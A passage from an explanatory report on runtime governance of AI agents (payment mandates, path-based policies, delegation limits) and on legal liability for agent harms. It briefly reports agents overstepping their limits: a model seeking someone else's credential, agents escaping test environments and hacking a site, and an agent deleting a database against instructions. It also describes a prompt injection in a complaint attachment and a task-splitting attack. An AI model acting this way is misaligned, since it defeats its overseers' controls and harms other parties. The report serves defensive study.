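2. The agent finds a pair. The merchant's software puts together a cart with the item, price and delivery details, and signs it.
3. The agent shows her the cart, and she picks a payment method from her digital wallet or a similar service.
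4. She approves on her own device, which signs the cart and payment details. The cart is now a *Cart Mandate*.
5. A separate *Payment Mandate* informs the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.

If the shopper won't be there to approve the cart, she signs the Intent Mandate in advance. It describes what she wants in ordinary language and can include a price limit, permitted merchants and an expiry date. The agent may then buy when it finds a match. The merchant still signs the cart and can require her to confirm if it is unsure what she wants.

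This arrangement would avoid much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because the merchant knows it is dealing with an agent and consents by signing. A merchant that doesn't want agents can decline to sign, and AP2 gives the user no way to override that refusal.

The signatures are good evidence of who approved which terms, but they cannot prove that the user read what she signed or that the agent recorded her request correctly. Under AP2, who bears a loss still depends on the card network's rules, the parties' contracts and the law.

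### The wrong size, then the $140 pair

Suppose a user wants size 8 running shoes for less than $100. She signs an Intent Mandate, and the agent buys a pair for $85 while she is at work, but the shoes that arrive are size 7. The signed record can help find the mistake if everyone agrees on which size was delivered.

| Size in her mandate | Size in the merchant's cart | Where the mistake happened |
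|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | The merchant sent the wrong pair |
| 8 | 7 | The agent ordered the wrong pair |
| None | 7 | The signed record cannot show it |

If the cart listed size 8, the merchant broke the contract and owes her the right shoes or a refund. She hardly needs AP2 for this, since an ordinary order confirmation would also prove the size ordered.

If her mandate specified size 8 and the cart listed size 7, the agent was wrong, but the merchant delivered what it had promised. If the merchant had received her mandate before signing the cart, she would have a decent argument that it should have noticed the mismatch. The record doesn't settle whether a merchant has to compare the two, or whether the agent's developer owes her the return postage. Her bank probably wouldn't treat the payment as unauthorised, because she had allowed a purchase of shoes at that price.

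The missing size is the most awkward case. She may have forgotten to mention it, or she may have told the agent, which then left it out of the mandate. Only the chat history could show which, and either way she signed a mandate without the size. In practice she would send the shoes back under the shop's returns policy, and nobody would argue about mandates over an $85 purchase. She couldn't do the same with a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong day.

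Suppose the agent buys a pair at $140. Comparing that price with the limit takes no judgement, so the agent, the merchant or the payment service could run software that refuses any cart above $100. The mandate would then work as a permission boundary. If no software checks the signed limit, it can only serve as evidence afterwards. Even a simple limit needs careful wording about what it includes, because a $95 pair with $8 delivery costs $103.

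If the payment goes through anyway, the record proves she had not approved $140. If the merchant had seen her limit, the record also weakens its claim to the money, because the merchant had reason to know the order was a mistake. On an ordinary website, with no mandate, the merchant could have said the order looked like any other. She still has to send the shoes back unworn, because keeping them would look like accepting the purchase.

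Her claim against the bank remains uncertain. The mandate proves that the agent exceeded its authority, but under Regulation E a customer who gave someone access to her account normally bears the loss. She would have to persuade the bank, or a court, that giving the agent access to $100 did not give it access to $140. The record also does not establish whether the merchant, the agent's developer or the payment service should repay her if each could have stopped the purchase.

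The outcome changes if she was present and approved the $140 cart on her phone. Her signature on the exact price would defeat nearly any claim that she hadn't agreed to it, even if she tapped the button without reading. A shopper who confirms several carts a day could easily develop the same approval fatigue as users of coding agents.

A price limit also does not limit quantity. An agent with permission to buy "running shoes under $100" might order a $95 pair from each of three shops. Each cart would comply with the mandate, and no shop would see the other two orders. To prevent this, the mandate would have to allow only one purchase or set a total budget, and some program would have to track the agent's purchases across all the shops.

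## Proposals to govern whole sequences of actions

Steps that are each permitted can add up to something nobody wanted, as with the three shoe orders that each stayed under the price limit. Suppose a company lets its support agent read customer records to answer customers' questions about orders, and send email outside the company to deal with suppliers. The company doesn't want the agent to send outside email after reading customer records, because the email could contain those records.

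A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because it allows or forbids reading and emailing separately, regardless of their order. If the company allows both, the agent can email a supplier and then read a record, which is harmless, but it can also read the record first and then send the email. To tell these cases apart, software has to know what the agent has already done each time the agent proposes an action. Researchers published several designs for such software in 2026, mostly as theory or early prototypes.

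### A policy that depends on the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general definition. They call the steps an agent takes on a task its *path*, and record the type, input and output of each step. A path covers the whole task, including any human approvals along the way, so it can contain several action sequences. A policy is then a function

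$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1],$$

where *A* is the agent's identity, $P_i$ the path so far, $s^*$ the action it proposes next, and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break policy *j*. The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so that an auditor can later recompute any decision.

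The support agent's rule needs only two values:

$$\pi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^* \text{ is an outside email and } P_i \text{ includes reading a customer record,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The software can set a flag when the agent first reads a record and check that flag before each email, instead of searching the whole path each time. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version, which labels data by sensitivity and scores an outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If customer records are at level 3 on a scale that ends at 4, every outside email the agent sends after reading one scores 0.75.

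A program called the policy engine combines the scores from all the policies into

$$v_i = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j),$$

the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. Depending on the score, the engine lets the action through, pauses it for a correction or a human decision, or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation chooses the thresholds. It also sets a risk budget, the expected number of rule-breaking tasks it will tolerate, and tries to get as much useful work done as it can within that budget.

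An ordinary access list is a special case of this function. It considers only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, and returns 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues call written instructions to the model a special case too in their abstract, but in their formal section they say prompting is "not a case at all". The formal section is right, because an instruction alone doesn't check what the model proposes, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

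However, the simple rule for the support agent is too strict, because the agent answers a question about an order by reading the customer's record and then emailing the customer, who is outside the company. Since the policy is based on both the path and the proposed email, it can make an exception when the agent has read only one customer's record and the email is addressed to that customer. An access list based only on the type of action can't make this exception.

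### Where the definition falls short

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments and acknowledge that much remains unsolved. Their main worry is calibration, which means that if actions get a score of 0.7, 70% of them should be violations. To check this, an organisation needs many recorded paths on which people have marked the violations, and nobody has enough yet. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, sells software built on these ideas and treats its scores as ratings of severity. Until someone calibrates the scores, a risk budget of 0.1 violating tasks has no definite meaning.

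The formula for combining scores also has problems. If 20 policies each give an action a score of 5%, the combined score is 64%, so the engine might block an action that no single policy rates as risky. The multiplication is valid only if the policies' risks are independent. Two policies that react to the same customer record would count one risk twice.

The risk budget also has a flaw that the paper doesn't mention. It counts only each task's score at the final step. Suppose the support agent emails out a customer's record and then closes the ticket. The paper's data-leak policy scores closing the ticket at zero because that step sends nothing outside, so the task adds nothing to the budget. Counting the highest score among the actions the engine allowed would fix this.

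The engine can't detect some other leaks on its own. An agent that writes and runs a script may appear to take one step, even if the script reads 500 records and sends them to another server. To catch this, the company has to run scripts in a closed environment that reports each operation separately. The agent could also save customer data in a shared folder, where another agent with no record of reading customer data might pick it up. The shared record Σ is meant for such cases, but it helps only if the sensitivity label stays with the data when an agent copies it. Kyvvu's shared record can also lag when many agents run at once, so it may miss some violations.

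### Proof at the point of action

Salfeld-Nebgen, whose design could have blocked the wrongful refund, focuses on what must be true when an agent acts and pays little attention to the steps that led there. The idea comes from institutions that control powerful people without supervising their thoughts. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, whatever reasoning led to the prescription. For agents, the paper proposes that three separate systems sign statements that the required conditions hold. Under its policy, an agent can release new software to a live system only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved the change, and a security scan found no serious weaknesses.

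The company could treat outside email the same way. The support agent would have no credential for the mail server. To send a message, it might need a signed statement from the privacy office's system that the recipient may receive customer data. This would add information missing from the path, which shows that the agent read a record but not whether the customer agreed to share it with a supplier.

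Salfeld-Nebgen's design can also make one action depend on an earlier one. After each approved action, the central program issues a signed receipt, which a later action can require. For example, if a patient has transferred from another clinic, the agent can't prescribe until it has a receipt for the release of the patient's medical records. Receipts work well for rules of the form "B only after A", but the support agent's rule is "not B after A", and an agent can leave out the receipt for A. The company would instead need its records database to sign a statement that the agent had read no customer data during the task, which is itself a check on the path.

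Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the design doesn't stop an agent that divides a harmful goal into legitimate steps, and recommends adding rules about the sequence where order matters for safety. Combining the two designs would also fix a weakness in one of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies, which blocks a high-risk agent's outside messages unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, the policy would let a manager's approval of a harmless email at step 3 also permit a leak by email at step 9. Salfeld-Nebgen's signed statements are each tied to one action, so a statement for the first email would not cover the later one.

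Some decisions depend on the owner's wishes as well as on facts and history. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount. The agent can't tell from that permission whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval. The proposed system checks the agent's permissions, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and the receiving website's description of what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. The system applies the strictest answer it gets from these sources, and a manager's approval cannot extend the agent's permissions.

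Permission can also create a duty. The company might let the support agent read a customer record on condition that it logs the access within 60 seconds. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that common policy languages can only allow or deny an action and have no built-in way to track such a duty. Their prototype attaches the duty to the permission, sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. It can also rank conflicting rules, so that authorisation from a named compliance office overrides a general ban on exporting data. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds in early measurements, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the prototype gives the duty to the agent as text, which the agent may ignore, and the alert goes out only after the agent has read the record.

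### When agents delegate to other agents

If the company gives one agent access to records and another access to email, the first can ask the second to send a message. The usual remedy is to require that a delegate's authority be a subset of its delegator's:

$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k.$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* limits what one agent can pass to another. At each handoff, the receiving agent gets only the rights that it requests and the sender already has. If the first agent lacks permission to send email, the second can't send email while working for it, even if the second has its own permission. The rule applies separately to the data an agent may access, what it may infer about people, the tools it may use and the actions it may take.

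The book illustrates this with a chain of agents that handles citizens' complaints for an Indian revenue office. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. A department agent mistakes this for part of its task and asks the software to let the next agent issue refunds. The department agent has no right to issue refunds, so the software grants only the right to update the complaint's status. The software also records that the instruction came from a retrieved document. The refund fails even if no agent recognises the attack.

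The subset rule doesn't solve the support agent's problem. Suppose a coordinating agent may both read records and send email. It asks one assistant to summarise a customer's history and another to email the summary to a supplier. Each assistant has fewer rights than the coordinator, as the rule requires, but the data still leaves the company. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that a system therefore has to check whether the combined result is authorised, as well as each access. The paper cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

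There is some evidence that path-based enforcement works. Tallam summarises research by Palumbo and colleagues in which a system tracked which results influenced each later action and enforced its rules outside the model. Compliance with policy rose from 48% to 93%.

The time limits on delegated authority may also be too long for software. In the complaints example, each grant of authority lasts 900 seconds. If the company withdrew permission but an already issued token stayed valid for that long, an agent taking ten actions a second could take 9,000 more. Tallam reports Parakhin's proposal to limit the number of actions instead of the time. A limit of 20 actions would hold however fast the agent worked.

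### How small errors compound

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simple model to estimate what these controls are worth. A task passes through *k* handoffs between agents. At each one there is a probability ε that the next agent receives a request for more authority than the sender has, perhaps because of an injected instruction or a developer's careless setting. If agents simply inherit whatever authority is available, the probability that the final action exceeds the original authority is

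$$P = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

If ε is 8%, a task has a 92% chance of getting through one handoff without a problem and a $0.92^8$, or 51.3%, chance of getting through eight. The other 48.7% of tasks end outside their authority.

The book then assumes that narrowing authority stops 95% of the excess requests at each handoff. That reduces the effective error rate from 8% to 0.4% per handoff, or 3.16% over eight handoffs. A final check of each action against the acting agent's own rights stops 90% of what remains, which leaves 0.32%.

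The model treats *drift* separately. An agent drifts when it misinterprets the goal without exceeding its permissions, for example when "find out why this customer is unhappy" gradually turns into "offer this customer a discount". The book puts drift at 34% over eight handoffs, or about 5% at each. Narrowing and the final check have no effect on it.

| Handoffs | Inherited authority | Narrowed authority | Narrowed authority and final check | Drift |
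|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 5% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 14% |
| 8 | 48.7% | 3.16% | 0.32% | 34% |

These results come from a model with illustrative error rates, not from measurements of real agents. The book's simulation of 20,000 tasks for each chain length confirms only that the algebra is correct. Each step in the model is a handoff between agents, so the model's 48.7% risk does not apply to a single agent that uses eight tools.

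The result depends heavily on the chosen rate. At 1% per handoff, 7.7% of eight-handoff tasks would exceed their authority, and keeping the total below 1% would require a rate under about 0.13%. The formula also assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent. If the errors occurred in the same 8% of tasks at every handoff, the total would stay at 8%.

It is also risky to assume that the controls fail independently. Comparing two lists of rights is simple, and software that does it properly should stop every excess request. The 5% that get through in the model probably represent handoffs where somebody configured the check badly or left it out. Such a gap would persist, so an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly.

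The table still suggests that narrowing authority accounts for most of the reduction in excess permissions, and that drift is by far the larger problem once authority is narrowed. Permission checks cannot reduce drift, but a shorter chain reduces both drift and excess permissions. Cutting the chain from eight handoffs to three lowers drift from 34% to 14%.

### What Singapore and American bank regulators ask for

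Singapore launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

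The first part includes limiting agents' powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. A company that set those limits with a list of approved tools could still let the support agent read a customer record and then email it. Singapore also advises human approval at significant checkpoints, which would help if the company recognised that an email becomes more significant once the agent has read customer data.

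Joshi and colleagues report that, in a security advisory, the American agencies CISA and NSA and allied governments' cybersecurity agencies recommend checking policy every time an agent uses a tool, not only when the agent starts. The agencies also recommend keeping a lasting record of what an agent did and on whose authority. Rules about sequences of actions require these checks, but a company could follow the advice by checking each tool use against an access list that ignores the agent's earlier actions.

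American bank regulators have moved more slowly. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' statistical models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the footnote, banks should use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it.

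The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank put a simple policy engine in front of an agent, SR 26-2 would therefore probably cover neither. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out for themselves how to control agents. The regulators have some reason for caution, since the 2011 approach was built around models that produce estimates, and checking an estimate against later results doesn't show whether an agent should have sent an email.

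Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. In April, the OCC promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, in *Model Risk Management* (2026). By June, regulators were privately asking banks how they used AI, according to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

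The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for what the OCC previously called AI, so the name doesn't imply a more advanced technology. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences grow, however simple the software. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, so an examiner can ask about a sequence of actions, but the framework doesn't require the bank to control it.

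Ranking agents by consequences works only if banks repeat it. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as an adviser, then gradually remove confirmations and raise its limits. Each change may be reasonable, but the agent ends up with powers that nobody decided to give it, under controls designed for a cautious trial.

### Objections to path rules and strict gates

Somebody has to foresee a leak before writing a rule against it. The company might classify email as an outside channel and forget that suppliers can read comments on its support tickets. It can reduce this risk by refusing every action it hasn't expressly allowed, but this also blocks legitimate work that nobody thought to list. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy without enforcement, to see what it would have blocked.

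These proposals also assume that today's agents don't plan ways around the rules. That may be too optimistic, and an agent can get around a rule without planning to. Anthropic's model searched for somebody else's credential when it lacked its own, apparently just to finish its task. A support agent whose email fails might try a ticket comment instead. The engine in Kaptein and colleagues' design ends the task when it blocks an action. That seems safer than Joshi and colleagues' prototype, which returns an error message and leaves the agent free to try something else.

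Logs are a weaker protection because they record a leak only after it has happened. They may be all a company has if it uses another firm's agent and can't intercept its actions. The company can still use a log to find out which customers to warn, and a series of refused requests can reveal an attack before it succeeds. But a log of every input and output also holds a second copy of the customer data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the decisions separately from the contents, so that most auditors never need to see that data.

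Strict gates still leave people with many actions to review. Tallam reports on one delegation system, designed by Chen, that let agents carry out 79.5% of actions alone, sent 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. At those rates, 10,000 actions a day would produce 610 requests for review. At five minutes each, these would occupy more than six full-time reviewers, not counting any time spent on the 1,440 blocked actions.

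The company can avoid most of the review queue by giving the support agent less access. For each task, the agent could receive one customer's record and a mail tool that writes only to that customer, while a separate agent without access to records handles suppliers. Ordinary permissions can enforce this without path rules or a reviewer. Path rules are more useful for jobs that require both reading customer records and emailing third parties, such as preparing a report on customer complaints for an outside auditor. If only those jobs go to a reviewer, the reviewer is more likely to read the report before it is sent.

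## Who pays when an AI system does harm

Some mistakes get past narrow permissions and careful reviewers, and somebody has to bear the loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, on a page linked from the reply, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare within days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

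Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's interpretation, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. The airline's own argument would also have excused it for mistakes by its human staff.

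Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The fares listed in the decision support damages of $670.88.)

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers found the airline careless mainly because it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. In practice, this comes close to making a company pay for any wrong answer that a customer reasonably believes. The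 decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the chatbot only gave advice and left Moffatt to buy the tickets, whereas an agent might have bought them itself.

### How older law fits software that chooses its own steps

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. It fits agents fairly well because it concerns what people did beforehand, such as how they tested the agent and what access they gave it. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that the coding agent would find a token meant for web domains, but anyone could foresee that an agent with a powerful token might delete something. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that negligence may become the dominant approach because it is flexible. However, negligence gives the victim no compensation if everyone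 took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway.

An employer's responsibility for its staff, called *vicarious liability*, would fill that gap. A delivery company pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, even if the company chose and trained the driver well. But the company is liable only if the driver did something legally wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. The British guidance on refund agents avoids this problem because consumer law puts the duty on the business directly.

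LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends a more radical solution, imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A court could then find that the agent itself had broken the law. But an agent has no money, so the law would still need a rule about which person or company pays.

*Agency law* covers people who act for others, and mainly determines when one person's promise binds another. An agent in this sense must be a person, so AI agents do not qualify. Treating software as its user's tool helps decide who must pay for a mistaken purchase, but is less useful to a stranger the software has injured.

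Under *product liability*, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes. Under *strict liability*, which often applies, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. This rule is easier to apply to a bottle that explodes because it departs from its maker's design than to a language model. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 may be working exactly as built, so the victim has to show that the design or the warnings were defective. To judge a design, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all.

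Negligence and product liability law also tend not to cover purely financial losses, except in cases such as Moffatt's, where someone relied on wrong information. The car rental firms that lost a Saturday's bookings when PocketOS's database disappeared would probably have to claim under their contracts, and software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes.

### California removes one defence

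The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rivers attributed this argument to Air Canada.

Defendants keep their other defences. They can argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available, according to a California Legislature analysis. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

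The act creates no new duty to pay. A victim must still prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without the act. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford paper that similarly argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility.

A company may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen what the agent did. These two defences will often rest on the same facts. The second is harder to win, because the company has to discuss what it knew about the agent's failures. It will be especially hard for developers who publish long lists of such failures, which unfortunately gives them a reason to publish less.

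Companies can also blame each other more easily when several agents are involved. If a travel agent's software hires a second company's agent, which hires a third, the victim may not know whose agent made the mistake. Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators could hold all the developers liable for the whole loss, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The last option gives the victim an obvious company to sue, but courts would still need logs of every handoff to decide whether the presumption was wrong.

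### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further than California's act because it changes what the victim has to prove. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

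A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects in later updates and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a company that supplies the model inside another company's agent may have to pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the importer or another company in the EU.

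The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. Once the victim has shown a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
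- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the damage. The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

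Much of the harm described in earlier sections falls outside the directive. It entitles individuals, not companies, to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. Neither PocketOS nor Moffatt could have used it.

It is also unclear who is liable for wrong advice, even when someone gets hurt. In 2021 the CJEU considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the tip and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the information, not the paper. The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either. A chatbot's maker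 could argue that its answers are also information, while a victim would reply that the defective product is the software that generates them. The victim probably has the better argument, but courts have yet to decide the question.

A directive binds private companies only through the national law that carries it out, so someone injured in a country that misses the December deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while. The EU also lacks a planned companion law that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, because the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the case for a renewed approach.

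### One company behind each self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars in advance. A car can be authorised to drive itself only if a named company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but they must take over when the car properly signals them to. The Act prevents the general pattern of occupants being blamed for software, though it might not have protected the safety driver in the Tempe crash, who was a test operator.

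A separate law, passed in 2018, governs compensation. The car's insurer pays the injured person, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, who may be the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to understand the software or work out whom to sue. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

interface, a European think tank, considers the Act a useful parallel for AI agents. It would be hard to copy in full. A car has a number plate, a fairly well-defined job and compulsory insurance, while an office agent may get new tools every month and leave no sign of who runs it. But the same approach could work for narrower products that already need approval, such as Utah's prescribing software.

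### "What do we do about the tool?"

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, gave the clearest statement of this position on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson objects to language that makes agents sound like people because it helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they caused. He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

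Ferguson thinks Congress should first see whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. In one of them, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied.

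Ferguson is right that a company should not escape liability by calling its agent "rogue". His comparison works best when the tool does what someone told it to. The PocketOS agent did something its instructions prohibited, and the comparison does not settle whether PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic should pay for that. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because the misuse would come from its customers. Both positions make sense if whoever instructs the tool is responsible for what it does. But on that view, the model's developer may owe nothing when a customer's routine instruction has a highly unusual result.

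*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini 2026, Just Security) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. American law gives this view some support, because the developer often has no contract with the victim, can blame the deployer's choices, and may persuade a court that its model is not a product.

Hacking law has another gap because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, requires intentional access by a person. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee the week after Ferguson's speech that such laws are poorly suited to agents. If nobody at a company meant its agent to break into another company's computers, that requirement may not be met. The victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness and might face the limits on recovering financial losses.

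Several proposals in Congress would narrow these gaps. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

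The SAFE AI Act has the broadest liability clause of the current proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which nobody intended. Hacking law may require intent, so it might not cover such a case.

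The draft also includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, November 2026), but penalties normally go to the government, not to victims. States could pass stronger rules. Most measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law, and the sponsors are still asking for comments.

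### One burst pipe under two laws

Suppose a company rents out a flat in the mountains near Lake Tahoe, California, and uses an AI agent to run the heating. Before leaving for two weeks in January, the tenant tells the agent to save as much money as it can. The agent turns the heating off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins $20,000 worth of furniture in the flat below. The agent's developer hadn't built in a minimum temperature, and the company hadn't set one on the boiler.

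Now move the building to the Austrian Alps, and assume that the developer released the agent in 2027 and that Austrian law follows the directive. The neighbour's task changes most for the developer:

| Who the neighbour sues | In California | In Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prove negligence, or persuade the court that the agent is a product with a defective design | Prove that the agent was defective, with help from disclosure and presumptions |
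| Landlord | Prove that it was careless to connect the agent without a minimum temperature | Prove carelessness under ordinary national law |
| Tenant | Prove that the instruction was careless | Prove carelessness under ordinary national law |

In California, the landlord, the developer and the tenant cannot defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The landlord can still blame the developer for leaving out a safeguard, and the developer can blame the landlord for not setting one. The tenant has the best defence, since few people would expect that asking an agent to save money would freeze the pipes.

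Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault for the $20,000 loss to the landlord, 40% to the developer and 10% to the tenant. Their shares are $10,000, $8,000 and $2,000. In California, a victim can collect all of an economic loss from any party found liable, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. If the landlord is bankrupt, the neighbour can still get the full $20,000 from the developer. But if the jury finds that the developer was not negligent and the agent was not defective, the neighbour can collect only from the landlord and the tenant.

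In Austria, the neighbour can claim the full loss from the developer without showing that anyone was careless. A heating system that lets pipes freeze in winter plainly falls short of the safety people expect, and if the developer withholds its logs, the court must presume a defect. The landlord's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the neighbour, although the developer can later try to recover part of it from the landlord. The result could change if the developer had built in a minimum temperature and the landlord had disabled it. It would also change if the flat below were a dental surgery, because the directive doesn't cover damage to equipment used only for work.

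### When the insurer excludes AI

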